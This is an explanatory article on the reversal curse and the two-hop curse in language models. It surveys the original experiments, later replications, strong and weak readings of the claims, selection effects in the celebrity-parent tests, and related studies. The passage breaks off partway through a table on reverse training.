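# Replications and disputed interpretations of the reversal curse and the two-hop curse

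## What are the reversal curse and the two-hop curse?

The reversal curse and the two-hop curse are two failures reported in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The reversal curse, reported in 2023, is a failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one used in training. A model trained on "A is B" cannot supply A when a question mentions only B. The two-hop curse, reported in 2024, is a failure to combine facts. A model that has learned two connected facts from separate texts cannot use them together to answer a question unless it writes out the intermediate step. Both reports attracted attention because these tasks seem easy for people. Researchers have since repeated the experiments, varied them and argued about what they mean, and a later version of the two-hop paper dropped both the name and its most general claim.

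### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network that makes predictions from text using a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. In next-token training, the usual method for chatbots, the model is given the beginning of a text and has to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then the next, and so on. Masked training, the main alternative, blanks out pieces of a text, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. The distinction matters for reversal because the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" gives a next-token model practice in predicting the office from the name, but not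 the other way around.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that changes the same weights using a smaller, deliberately chosen set of text. Experimenters can use fine-tuning to insert a fact into a model by writing sentences about a person who does not exist and training the model on them. If the model can then answer questions about that person correctly more often than chance, it must have learned the answers from those sentences. An invented fact taught this way is called a synthetic fact, while a real fact learned in pretraining is called a natural fact. With synthetic facts, the experimenter knows exactly what text the model was trained on and in which order. But fine-tuning on a few invented sentences may not work the way pretraining does, and several of the later disputes involve this concern.

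A model can also use a fact that isn't stored in its weights if the fact is in the prompt, the text that a user gives it. This is like taking an open-book exam. Both curses concern the closed-book case, in which the model has to retrieve facts from its weights.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can read that result instead of having to carry it internally. Latent reasoning happens inside the network, with no written steps before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to systems that use more computing power on intermediate steps, so a test of latent reasoning removes something that current models rely on. Such tests are still useful for safety because people can read a chain of thought to check it for bad intentions,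 which they cannot easily do with latent reasoning.

### Daphne Barrington and "A Journey Through Time"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. They then asked the models for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

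A forward question follows the order in which the training sentence gave the fact, and a reverse question follows the opposite order. The training sentence about Daphne Barrington gave her name first and then her description, so "Who is Daphne Barrington?" is a forward question and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is a reverse question. Other sentences in the experiment put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", so a question that asks for the composer's name is forward.

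The main result was that models often answered correctly in the forward direction but almost never in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model such as GPT-4 infers "B is A" perfectly well when the prompt contains "A is B", so ignorance of how the word "is" works does not explain the result. The failure appears when the model has to rely on a fact stored in its weights.

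### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

For the second finding, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented married couples and their birthplaces. Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. (The names are strange because the authors picked ones that are a single token each, for convenience.)

"Who is Russ's spouse?" and "Where was Hay born?" are one-hop questions, since each needs one stored fact. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, since it needs both facts chained together. Hay, Russ's spouse, is the bridge entity, the person or thing that links the two facts. In the paper's notation, the three entities are $e_1$ (Russ), $e_2$ (Hay) and $e_3$ (Hay's birthplace). Training supplies the links $e_1 \rightarrow e_2$ and $e_2 \rightarrow e_3$, and the test question mentions $e_1$ and asks for $e_3$ without mentioning $e_2$.

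Where the two facts appear in the training data matters a lot. In separate-document training, no single text contains both the marriage and the birthplace, while in same-document training the two always appear together. The two-hop curse is a claim about separate-document training, where the models learned each fact and could chain the two when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. From this result and tests on real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning", a much broader claim that did not last.

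Later work by the same authors added a semi-synthetic two-hop test, in which one fact is synthetic and the other natural. For instance, they taught a model that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it having learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

Overlapping groups of researchers wrote the two papers. Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the reversal failure while working on an earlier study of situational awareness in language models. The paper about it appeared in September 2023, and Berglund and colleagues published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, who had all worked on the first paper, released the two-hop paper in November 2024 with a title modelled on the earlier one. They suggested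 that both failures might occur because these networks process, store and retrieve information in a strictly one-way pass. They later added a warning to the paper that newer research had produced contradictory evidence, and the next revision dropped the word "curse".

### Strong and weak forms of each claim

"The model fails to reverse facts" can mean two different things, and people who disagree about the reversal curse sometimes have different meanings in mind. To tell the two apart, readers need to know how the experiments are scored.

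Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's output matches the expected answer word for word. It should be compared with a chance baseline, the score a model would get if it had learned no link between question and answer. In the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model that answered every question with a random name from a group of 30 would be right 3.3% of the time, so a score of 3% in the reverse direction is no evidence that the model learned the link.

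Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, because it depends only on the answer the model outputs. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington", in reply to the question about who directed the film, from one in a million to one in a thousand. Training would have created a link in the reverse direction, but the model would still output a different answer and accuracy would still be zero. Researchers can detect such a link with log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given answer. They prefer it to the raw probability because multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens produces tiny numbers, whereas their logarithms can be added. With natural logarithms, a log-probability of −10 is a probability of about one in 22,000.

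The strong form of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues asserted, is that the right answer in the reverse direction is no more likely than a random one. That is, $P(n \mid d)$ is no higher than $P(n_r \mid d)$, where $d$ is the description, $n$ is the correct name and $n_r$ is a random name from the same training set. The weak form is only that the model does worse in one direction than in the other.

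The two-hop finding also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that, without a chain of thought, a model gives the right city no higher probability than another city from the test. Balesni and colleagues tested this by comparing the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer, with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. If the two losses match, the model has learned nothing that helps it predict the right answer. The weak form is that models do worse on two-hop questions without a chain of thought than with one.

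The strong form is much easier to refute, because a single solid above-chance result is enough to disprove it for the setup tested. The same result is compatible with the weak form. A wide gap between the two directions supports only the weak form.

The strong form of the reversal curse is hard to test with natural facts, such as which politician holds which office, because it concerns only facts that training showed in one order. Outsiders have no access to the pretraining text of most widely used models, so they cannot check which orders it contained. GPT-J and Bloom are exceptions, since researchers have searched their pretraining data for mentions of particular people and things. If a model answers in both directions, its training text may have contained the fact in both orders, so the success would not count against even the strong form.

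### Right and wrong answers that mislead

A spurious success is a right answer that the model reaches without the ability being tested. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a model that has to complete a sentence about the Summer Olympics held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The sentence breaks off after "the country of", and the model has to supply the host. It is meant to identify the bridge entity, 1984, and then the host that year, the United States. But many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, and a model could produce the answer from that association alone. It could also answer "United States" without using the mention of Johansson, because that phrase so often follows "the country of". Either shortcut gives the right answer here, but would give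 a wrong one for an American actor born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul, so the choice of test questions matters a great deal.

In a spurious failure, by contrast, the model has the ability but the setup causes a wrong answer. Berglund and colleagues raised a possible case. When they asked GPT-4 who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it did not name Tom Cruise. But OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, and the model may have overgeneralized from that training. If so, it was scored as unable to give an answer that it could have given. When they announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Berglund and colleagues also noted that GPT-4 sometimes answered this question correctly with a different prompt. This suggests some caution about treating one wrong answer as evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

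Synthetic facts remove most spurious successes, because only the experimenters' sentences link Daphne Barrington to anything. But they make spurious failures more likely, since the training is short, narrow and unlike the way a model normally learns facts. Natural facts carry less risk of spurious failure and more of spurious success. No single design avoids both errors well, so when reading any result, it helps to check first which error the setup makes more likely.

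### What a follow-up study can test

Later experiments on a known finding can test whether the effect recurs under the same conditions, how far it extends, or whether the original interpretation is correct. People tend to call all of them replications.

The most modest of these is to test whether the effect recurs. Researchers fine-tune the same kind of model on the same kind of invented sentences and ask it the same kind of question. If the effect disappeared, the likely explanations would be a bug, an unlucky choice of training settings or a fluke.

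Researchers can test how far an effect extends by using a different family of models, teaching the facts in pretraining, or switching from next-token to masked training. They can also change the relation. For example, Berglund and colleagues proposed using spatial facts to test whether a model that learns "The cup is on the table" also learns that the table is under the cup. If a model passes such a test, the claim applies more narrowly, but the original measurement can still be correct.

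Researchers can accept the same results and still disagree about what they mean. Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in two ways. First, they called it a failure of logical deduction, because "B is A" follows from "A is B". But they conceded that nobody can directly test whether a model has made the deduction, since models are trained to predict what people would write, not what is true. Second, they called it a failure of meta-learning, which here means learning a general pattern in how facts appear in text. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a good learner that has seen one order should give the other a higher probability. Repeating the Daphne Barrington experiment would not show which description is right. The Russ and Hay result is also ambiguous. A score at chance level is equally consistent with a model that cannot combine facts without writing out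 the intermediate steps and with one that can, but did not learn these particular facts in a usable form.

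## Does the reversal failure recur in other models and other studies?

The reversal failure has recurred in almost every study that trained a next-token model on facts about named people or things in one order and then tested it in the other. At least five other groups have found it since 2023, using fine-tuning, training from scratch, and a method that estimates the effect of a single training sentence. Most measured only accuracy, and a score near zero is consistent with the strong form but doesn't prove it. The fictitious-celebrity experiment by Berglund and colleagues tested the strong form more directly.

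### Thirty facts in each order

GPT-4 invented the names and descriptions, and the researchers assigned them at random to three subsets of 30 facts. One subset put the name first in every training sentence, and another put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers did not test models on this third subset, but included it because a model that saw many facts in both orders might learn that such facts are reversible and apply this to the rest. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, so the training set contained 3,600 short documents, none of which mentioned more than one celebrity.

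Each test fact had ten new wordings that the model had not seen in training. These are the exact-match scores of the largest model, GPT-3-175B, which has 175 billion weights:

| What the model had to supply | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| The description | 50.0% | 0.1% |

The published table groups the scores by training subset, which puts 96.7% beside 0.1%. Grouping them by type of answer is fairer, because a model can reproduce a name word for word more easily than a long description. Berglund and colleagues partly attribute the 50.0% score to this difference.

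The 0.0% accuracy for names is below the 3.3% chance baseline, and a later rerun suggests why. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities. The model gave the highest scores to names it had been trained to predict, regardless of the description. In the original experiment, GPT-3 had been trained to predict names after descriptions only for the other two subsets. If it behaved like Gemini, it would answer every reverse question with a name from those subsets, and its accuracy would be zero even if training had made the correct name somewhat more likely.

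### Was the right name any likelier?

Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the right name, then did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. They repeated this for four sizes of GPT-3, each fine-tuned with three random seeds, for 12 runs in total. The table shows the right name's average minus the random name's, so a positive number would mean the model gave the right name a higher log-probability on average.

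| Model size | First run | Second run | Third run | Lowest p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15 | −0.43 | −0.97 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99 | −0.28 | −0.45 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.94 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −0.19 | −0.70 | +0.28 | 0.62 |

None of the 12 differences is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A second test, which compares the whole distribution of scores rather than just the average, also showed no significant differences. The random name had a higher average score than the right one in 11 of the 12 runs, and overall it was about 1.7 times as likely.

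The right name came out ahead in only one of the twelve runs, whereas it should have done so in most of them if training had created a reverse link of any size. This supports the strong form. It is weak evidence for the stranger idea that training made the right name *less* likely. Twelve fair coin flips would split this unevenly only about 0.6% of the time, but the runs were not independent. They all used the same 30 facts, and runs of the same size started from the same pretrained weights. If the right names happened to be slightly less probable than the random ones before training, that difference would show up in many of the runs.

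The choice of random names may also have biased the comparison. The paper describes them only as names from the fine-tuning set. If the draw covered all 90 names, about two-thirds of the wrong names came from the subsets that trained the model to produce names after descriptions. That training would have made those names more likely, which could explain the 11 negative results and also hide a small gain for the right name.

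Thirty facts also make for a fairly imprecise test. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.6 for the difference in most runs, so a typical run is compatible with the right name being anywhere from about five times less likely than the random one to about twice as likely. Even a doubling would be tiny, because the right name typically had a probability of about one in 35,000 in the reverse direction. In the forward direction, the model put the right name first nearly every time. The data therefore rule out a reverse link anywhere near as strong as the forward one, but they don't show that there is no reverse link.

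### Attempts to make the failure go away

Sometimes a model fails to learn something only because the training settings were poor. Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into each step) on GPT-3-350M, and 12 combinations on Llama-7b, a model from Meta. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with all 32 combinations.

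They also tested a larger version of the dataset, with 100 facts per subset and 100 wordings of each, or 40,000 documents in total. After one training run, GPT-3-350M supplied the right name 99.9% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in the reverse direction, a failure as clear as the original result. For descriptions, the scores were 9.8% and 0.0%. The description scores are weak evidence of a reversal failure, since the model could rarely reproduce a description word for word even when the question followed the trained order.

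Another attempt used a different fine-tuning method, prompt tuning, which learns a short sequence of artificial tokens to place in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers trained Llama-7b this way on 30 wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact. The model then predicted her name about as well after descriptions of other people as after her own. This comparison is better designed than the one with random names because the name stays the same and only the prompt changes, so the result can't be skewed by some names being more probable than others regardless of the prompt. But the experiment covers only one fact and an unusual kind of training.

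A separate experiment used instructions instead of celebrities. The training data paired questions with answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One set of models saw instructions with the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other saw instructions with the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). Each dataset had 1,100 pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included a worked example, with the question followed by the answer, so that the models could learn what the instructions meant. The test used the remaining 100 questions.

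Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Seven percent is more than a model would get by picking a trained answer at random. Berglund and colleagues explain the excess by noting that a question about a book, for example, narrows down the plausible answers, so a model can sometimes guess correctly without having stored the pairing. The score drifted between 0 and 7% during training without settling, which fits guessing. Because the correct chance baseline is uncertain, this experiment clearly establishes the weak form but is only consistent with the strong one.

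### The influence of a single sentence

All of these tests used fine-tuning, which may not work the way pretraining does. Evidence about pretrained models came a month before the reversal curse paper, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, set out to find which training texts are responsible for a given output, and they studied models of up to 52 billion weights.

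An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular text. Retraining the model each time would answer the question directly, but at enormous cost. The influence function uses calculus to approximate the answer from the finished model:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, \mathbf{H}^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

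Here $z$ is the added text, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The last term, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the added text, gives the direction in which that text would move the weights. The middle term adjusts for the rest of the training data, which constrains some changes in the weights more than others. The first term converts the shift in the weights into a change in $f$. The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to compute exactly for large models, and Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

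The training texts with the most influence on the George Washington sentence consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, the researchers made up the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much training on various other sentences would raise the probability that the model completes it with "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. With the name first, the influence was weaker but did not disappear. Deleting the words about the presidency from the name-first sentence left its influence unchanged, so the remaining influence came from the appearance of the name, not from its link to the office. A second invented fact, that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same pattern.

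The effect also appeared in translation. When the query was a request to translate an English passage into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential texts gave the English first. Swapping the order in these texts usually cut their influence at least tenfold. In one example printed in the paper, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but that is still close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

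The deletion test supports the strong form, since a reversed sentence added nothing beyond making the name more familiar. However, an influence function describes only small changes around the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might still learn to connect the two orders through larger changes over the course of training. They also considered only some of the model's layers. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights need not match a change in its behaviour. Still, the method can at least find obvious connections. When Grosse and colleagues looked for texts that influenced the completion of six famous passages, the top results always included the passages themselves. The method's agreement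 with the fine-tuning results is useful mainly because the two approaches have different weaknesses.

### Models trained from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch, which avoided both fine-tuned facts and uncertain pretraining data. Their paper appeared within days of Berglund and colleagues' paper. They used synthetic biographies of 100,000 people as training text, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Every biography began with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

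The models then trained on reverse questions and correct answers about half of the people, and were tested on the same kinds of question about the other half. Unfamiliarity with the type of question therefore could not by itself explain a failure. Some questions were hard or even ambiguous, such as asking for the name of a person born on a given date. But accuracy was near zero even on the easiest question, which gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name.

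More varied text did not help, even when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. After training on similar data, models correctly answered forward questions about new people more than 96% of the time, so they had stored the facts and could retrieve them. Larger models trained on up to 50 times as much data also failed at reverse questions. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, which meant the question was no longer a reverse one.

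Allen-Zhu and Li's result is the best evidence that the failure is not an artifact of fine-tuning. They reported accuracy, not the probability of the right name, so their result confirms an extreme version of the weak form but leaves open whether a faint reverse link exists. They also found a similar gap in GPT-4, which gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* correctly 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8%. This is weaker evidence, because many people who know a text well would also struggle to recall the sentence before a given one.

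One possible explanation is that the reverse direction is harder to learn. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, teaching each direction separately. When every string had exactly one partner, the loss was 3.60 in both directions. The losses differed only when several strings shared a partner. The equal losses are not very strong evidence against the explanation, since both were far from the zero that a perfect model would reach. The experiment also doesn't test whether learning one direction gives the other, because the model was trained on both. It does suggest that the difficulty with one-to-one facts is in transferring what was learned in one direction to the other.

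### Newer models, and some exceptions

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues reran the experiment with the original celebrity data but scored it differently. They compared the probability of the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones, so guessing should be right about a quarter of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near that level before fine-tuning and near zero afterwards, although it did very well when the facts were in its prompt. The result confirms the failure in a different family of models, but it is not a clean test of the strong form because the model was biased towards names it had been trained to predict.

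*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found the same result in a newer model, Google's Gemma-3 4B from 2025. The paper mainly compares ways of training, including ordinary next-token training. After ordinary training, the model scored near 0% on reversed facts, including those about the fictitious celebrities, even though the training data showed many other facts in both orders. This study and the Gemini 1.5 Flash study are not fully independent, because Arslan Chaudhry worked on both. Neither shows how the largest models of 2026 would do after the same fine-tuning, since Gemma-3 4B has only four billion weights and Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024.

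Family relationships allow a finer test because the relation can change while the order of the names stays the same. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on sentences such as "A is the father of B". When asked for the son of A, the models reached over 95% accuracy in the best conditions. That question uses the inverse relation, but A still comes first and B is still the answer. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy dropped sharply. This confirms the weak form and links it to the order of the names.

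Lampinen and colleagues got a positive result in another experiment. They built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense ones, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. After fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right reversed statement more often than chance, even though the wrong options were plausible and came from elsewhere in the network. Read literally, the strong form of the reversal curse fails in this setup. But the model may not have reversed anything. If the articles state that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, a model could connect eagles with birds through the wings. Coda-Forno and colleagues found almost no reversal in Gemma-3 with the same material, but they required the model to produce the answer, which is harder than scoring it above the alternatives.

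Some of the same researchers now treat reversal as one case of a wider problem that includes the two-hop failure. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with rats that explore a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. In classic experiments, such rats later went straight to the food or water when they needed it, so they had learned where it was before that knowledge was useful. The paper argues that language models mostly learn what their training text requires them to predict, and that text only implies the reversed fact. The comparison adds no separate evidence for the strong form.

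The clearest exception comes from Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind all of these models, on invented facts. Some entities appeared in facts stated in both directions, so that the models could learn the rule, and others appeared in facts stated in only one. With names made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, the models scored 0.0% on the missing directions, however many layers they had. Wang and Sun then replaced each name with a single unique symbol. The same kind of network now usually ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (the score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second). This contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's broadest conclusion, that left-to-right training makes reversal impossible unless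 the data already contains the reversed fact. It doesn't help models that learn from names, because real text does not supply a unique symbol for every person.

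## Do questions about real celebrities and their parents show the reversal curse?

In 2023 GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parents, but it usually failed to name the celebrity when given a parent's name. This gap became the best-known illustration of the reversal curse, although it is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts. The gap is too large to be explained by how the researchers chose their questions. But obscure names, refusals and ambiguous questions could have contributed to it, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training text gave the names in one order or both. Later tests on real people and real text also found that models usually do worse in the reverse direction, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

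### From 1,000 celebrities to 1,573 pairs

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular people on IMDb, a film and television database, in June 2023 and asked GPT-4 to name each person's mother and father. GPT-4 named the parent in 79% of these approximately 2,000 questions, which gave them 1,573 child–parent pairs.

They then turned each pair around and asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent. They asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. A note to one of the paper's figures gives 28%, probably because it averages the ten tries, as the same figure does for GPT-3.5.

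The 79% is a share of about 2,000 questions, while the 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs that came out of the first step. A pair was included only if GPT-4 had named the parent, so GPT-4's forward score on these pairs is 100% by construction, as the paper acknowledges.

The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, a news report on the paper, said that the model could reproduce 519 facts in only one direction. But 519 is 33% of 1,573, so it is more likely the number that GPT-4 got right in *both* directions, which would leave 1,054 that it got right in only one. The list also depends on the run, as *CIS 7000 Project 1*, a student project that used the same celebrities and prompts, ended up with 1,515 pairs rather than 1,573.

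### What selecting the pairs does to the comparison

Choosing questions that a model has already answered correctly in one direction can produce a gap even if the model is equally good at both. Suppose a model faces 1,000 facts and gets 600 right in each direction, but not quite the same 600:

| | Reverse right | Reverse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward right** | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| **Forward wrong** | 150 | 250 | 400 |
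| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model scores 60% in both directions. If we keep only the 600 facts it got right in the forward direction, its forward score becomes 100% and its reverse score becomes 75% (450 out of 600). This 25-point gap comes entirely from the selection. Keeping only the facts it got right in reverse would create the same gap in the opposite direction.

GPT-4's 33% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 100% it scores on the same pairs. The 79% is a fairer comparison, though selection could distort that too. About 427 parent questions produced no pair, so GPT-4 was never asked the reverse versions. If it had failed all of them, its reverse score over all 2,000 questions would be about 26%. If it had answered all of them correctly, which is hard to believe, the score would be about 47%. Both are far below 79%, so selection can't have created the gap, though it can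 exaggerate it.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama-1, Meta's first Llama family. They had not used these models to choose the pairs, so the selection did not guarantee that the models could name the parent. All of them were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

This only partly removes the problem, because the list still consists of facts that GPT-4 knew in the forward direction. If a fact often appears on the web with the celebrity first, GPT-4 probably learned it that way, and so did other models trained on similar text. The list therefore favours the forward direction for them too, though less than for GPT-4. A cleaner test would take the pairs from a reference work without asking any model first.

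### Obscure parents, siblings and refusals

The two questions in each pair differ in more than their order. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" starts from a world-famous name, while "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" starts from a name that few people know. Readers raised this in the comments on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, the post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues that announced the paper. One pointed out that names are ambiguous. People can assume that "Tom Cruise" means the most famous person of that name, but several women may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and none is famous in her own right. A model might fail on the reverse question because it has learned little about the name, whatever the order of the facts.

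It isn't clear how people would do on the same questions. Some commenters expected people to show the same gap. Another expected the opposite, since many people would recognise the name of Cruise's mother without being able to produce it. The authors said that if anyone ran the experiment, they would include the results in a later version.

The wording also matters because the reverse prompt was for "a child" of the parent, so a brother or sister of the celebrity would be a true answer scored as wrong. The researchers asked ten times for this reason. If GPT-4 could name two children and chose each half the time, it would average 50% but would almost certainly name the right one at least once in ten tries. Ten tries seem to have raised the overall score only from 28% to 33%, so random choice between siblings probably explains few of the failures. But repetition doesn't help if the model always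 names a more famous sibling.

The prompt also told the model to answer "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or not applicable, and gave three worked examples. Two had real answers (a child of Barack Obama and the mother of Elon Musk). The third asked for the mother of Kathy Pratt, who is herself the mother of the actor Chris Pratt, and gave the answer "I don't know". This was the only example that named a celebrity's obscure parent, as every reverse question did. It could have made the models more likely to answer "I don't know" to reverse questions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

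Refusals on privacy grounds are better documented. When a journalist at The Decoder asked GPT-4 who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it replied that it respected the privacy of people who are not public figures. Training to protect privacy may have lowered GPT-4's score, but it can't explain why the Llama-1 models, which had only been pretrained, showed a gap in the same direction.

Shared surnames could instead make the reverse score too high. Many parents have the same surname as their famous child, and a model can use it to guess the child's name. The prompt for the Llama models included an example of such a pair, with Jennifer Lawrence as the child of Karen Lawrence. A model whose training data never mentioned Karen Lawrence could still answer correctly by naming the most famous Lawrence in that data.

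Berglund and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining text, which they think rarely puts the parent first. Articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but hardly anyone writes articles about his mother that mention him. If models could freely reverse what they learn, this imbalance would not matter much, so a gap that came from it would support at least the weak form of the reversal curse. But we would expect a similar gap just because the parents are obscure. Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from this experiment "somewhat tentative" because they did not know what was in the training set. For the same reason, the 33% of reverse questions that GPT-4 answered correctly don't count against the strong form.

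### A badly chosen example

Most people who have heard of the reversal curse have heard the example of Tom Cruise's mother, which appears in the paper's abstract and first figure. A commenter on the announcement objected that different sources call her by different names, so a model might fail to recognise "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" even if it could identify Cruise's mother by another name. The commenter thought most of the other examples worked. One of the authors agreed that the example was "not well chosen" and said that they had not known about the problem when they published.

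Berglund and colleagues gave readers a harder list, made up of minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. They told readers to check first that the model can name the parent, and then to ask for the child in a separate conversation that never mentions the child's name. The different surnames stop the model from guessing the child's name from the parent's, and the separate conversation stops it from copying the answer out of its prompt. Checking first that the model can name the parent is sensible for demonstrating a single failure, but it repeats the selection problem if someone uses the results to compare success rates.

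Another commenter got the right answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer from GPT-4 by telling it to list famous celebrities and their mothers if it did not know. GPT-4 usually reached the answer quickly. It was still recalling facts in the forward direction, from celebrity to mother, and could read off the celebrity's name once Pfeiffer appeared in its list. This fits the idea that the model had stored the fact but could recall it only when starting from the celebrity. A correct answer after a chain of thought is therefore not evidence of a reverse link.

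### Biographies, idioms and Bible verses

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real material between June and September 2023, and some of their tests avoid the problem of obscure parents. For one test, they selected the 33,617 of 582,659 Wikipedia biographies that gave a birth date, birthplace, occupation and death date. They asked GPT-3.5 for each person's birth date and kept the 4,779 people whose date it got right. They asked for the birth date given the name (the forward question) and for the name given the birth date, birth city and occupation (the reverse question).

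Everyone on this list was dead, so privacy training was less likely to interfere, and the questions weren't about parents. Both models did much worse on the reversed questions. But the list again included only people for whom GPT-3.5, at least, had answered the forward question correctly, and people would also find it hard to identify someone from a date and a city.

Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with Chinese idioms and poetry are fairer because they don't depend on an obscure name. The question and the answer are parts of the same familiar phrase. For the idiom test, they hid one character in each of 2,244 common four-character idioms and asked the models to fill it in. Supplying the first character from the other three is the reverse task. They estimated that an average Chinese person with a middle school education would get over 80% of these right, though they did not measure this. The poetry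 test used 233 pairs of well-known lines, and the models had to supply either the second line or the first. The models had trouble with the reverse versions of both tests. However, these tests are further from the original claim, because reciting a phrase is different from knowing a fact about a person.

The Bible was an exception, because GPT-4 could often give the verse before a given one. It did so by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so no step requires recalling text in reverse order. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore did not count this as a true reversal. They presented all of these tests only as illustrations, since they could not check the training text.

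### The same question with more reversed text

The best evidence that order matters for real facts comes from a study that changed the word order of the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them about celebrities and their parents. They trained one model on each text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact in some of the reversed texts. A sentence saying that Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer would then also appear in reverse, with her name before his. The table shows how often a model gave the right answer at least once in ten tries.

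| Training text | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, normal order | 2.7% | 3.2% |
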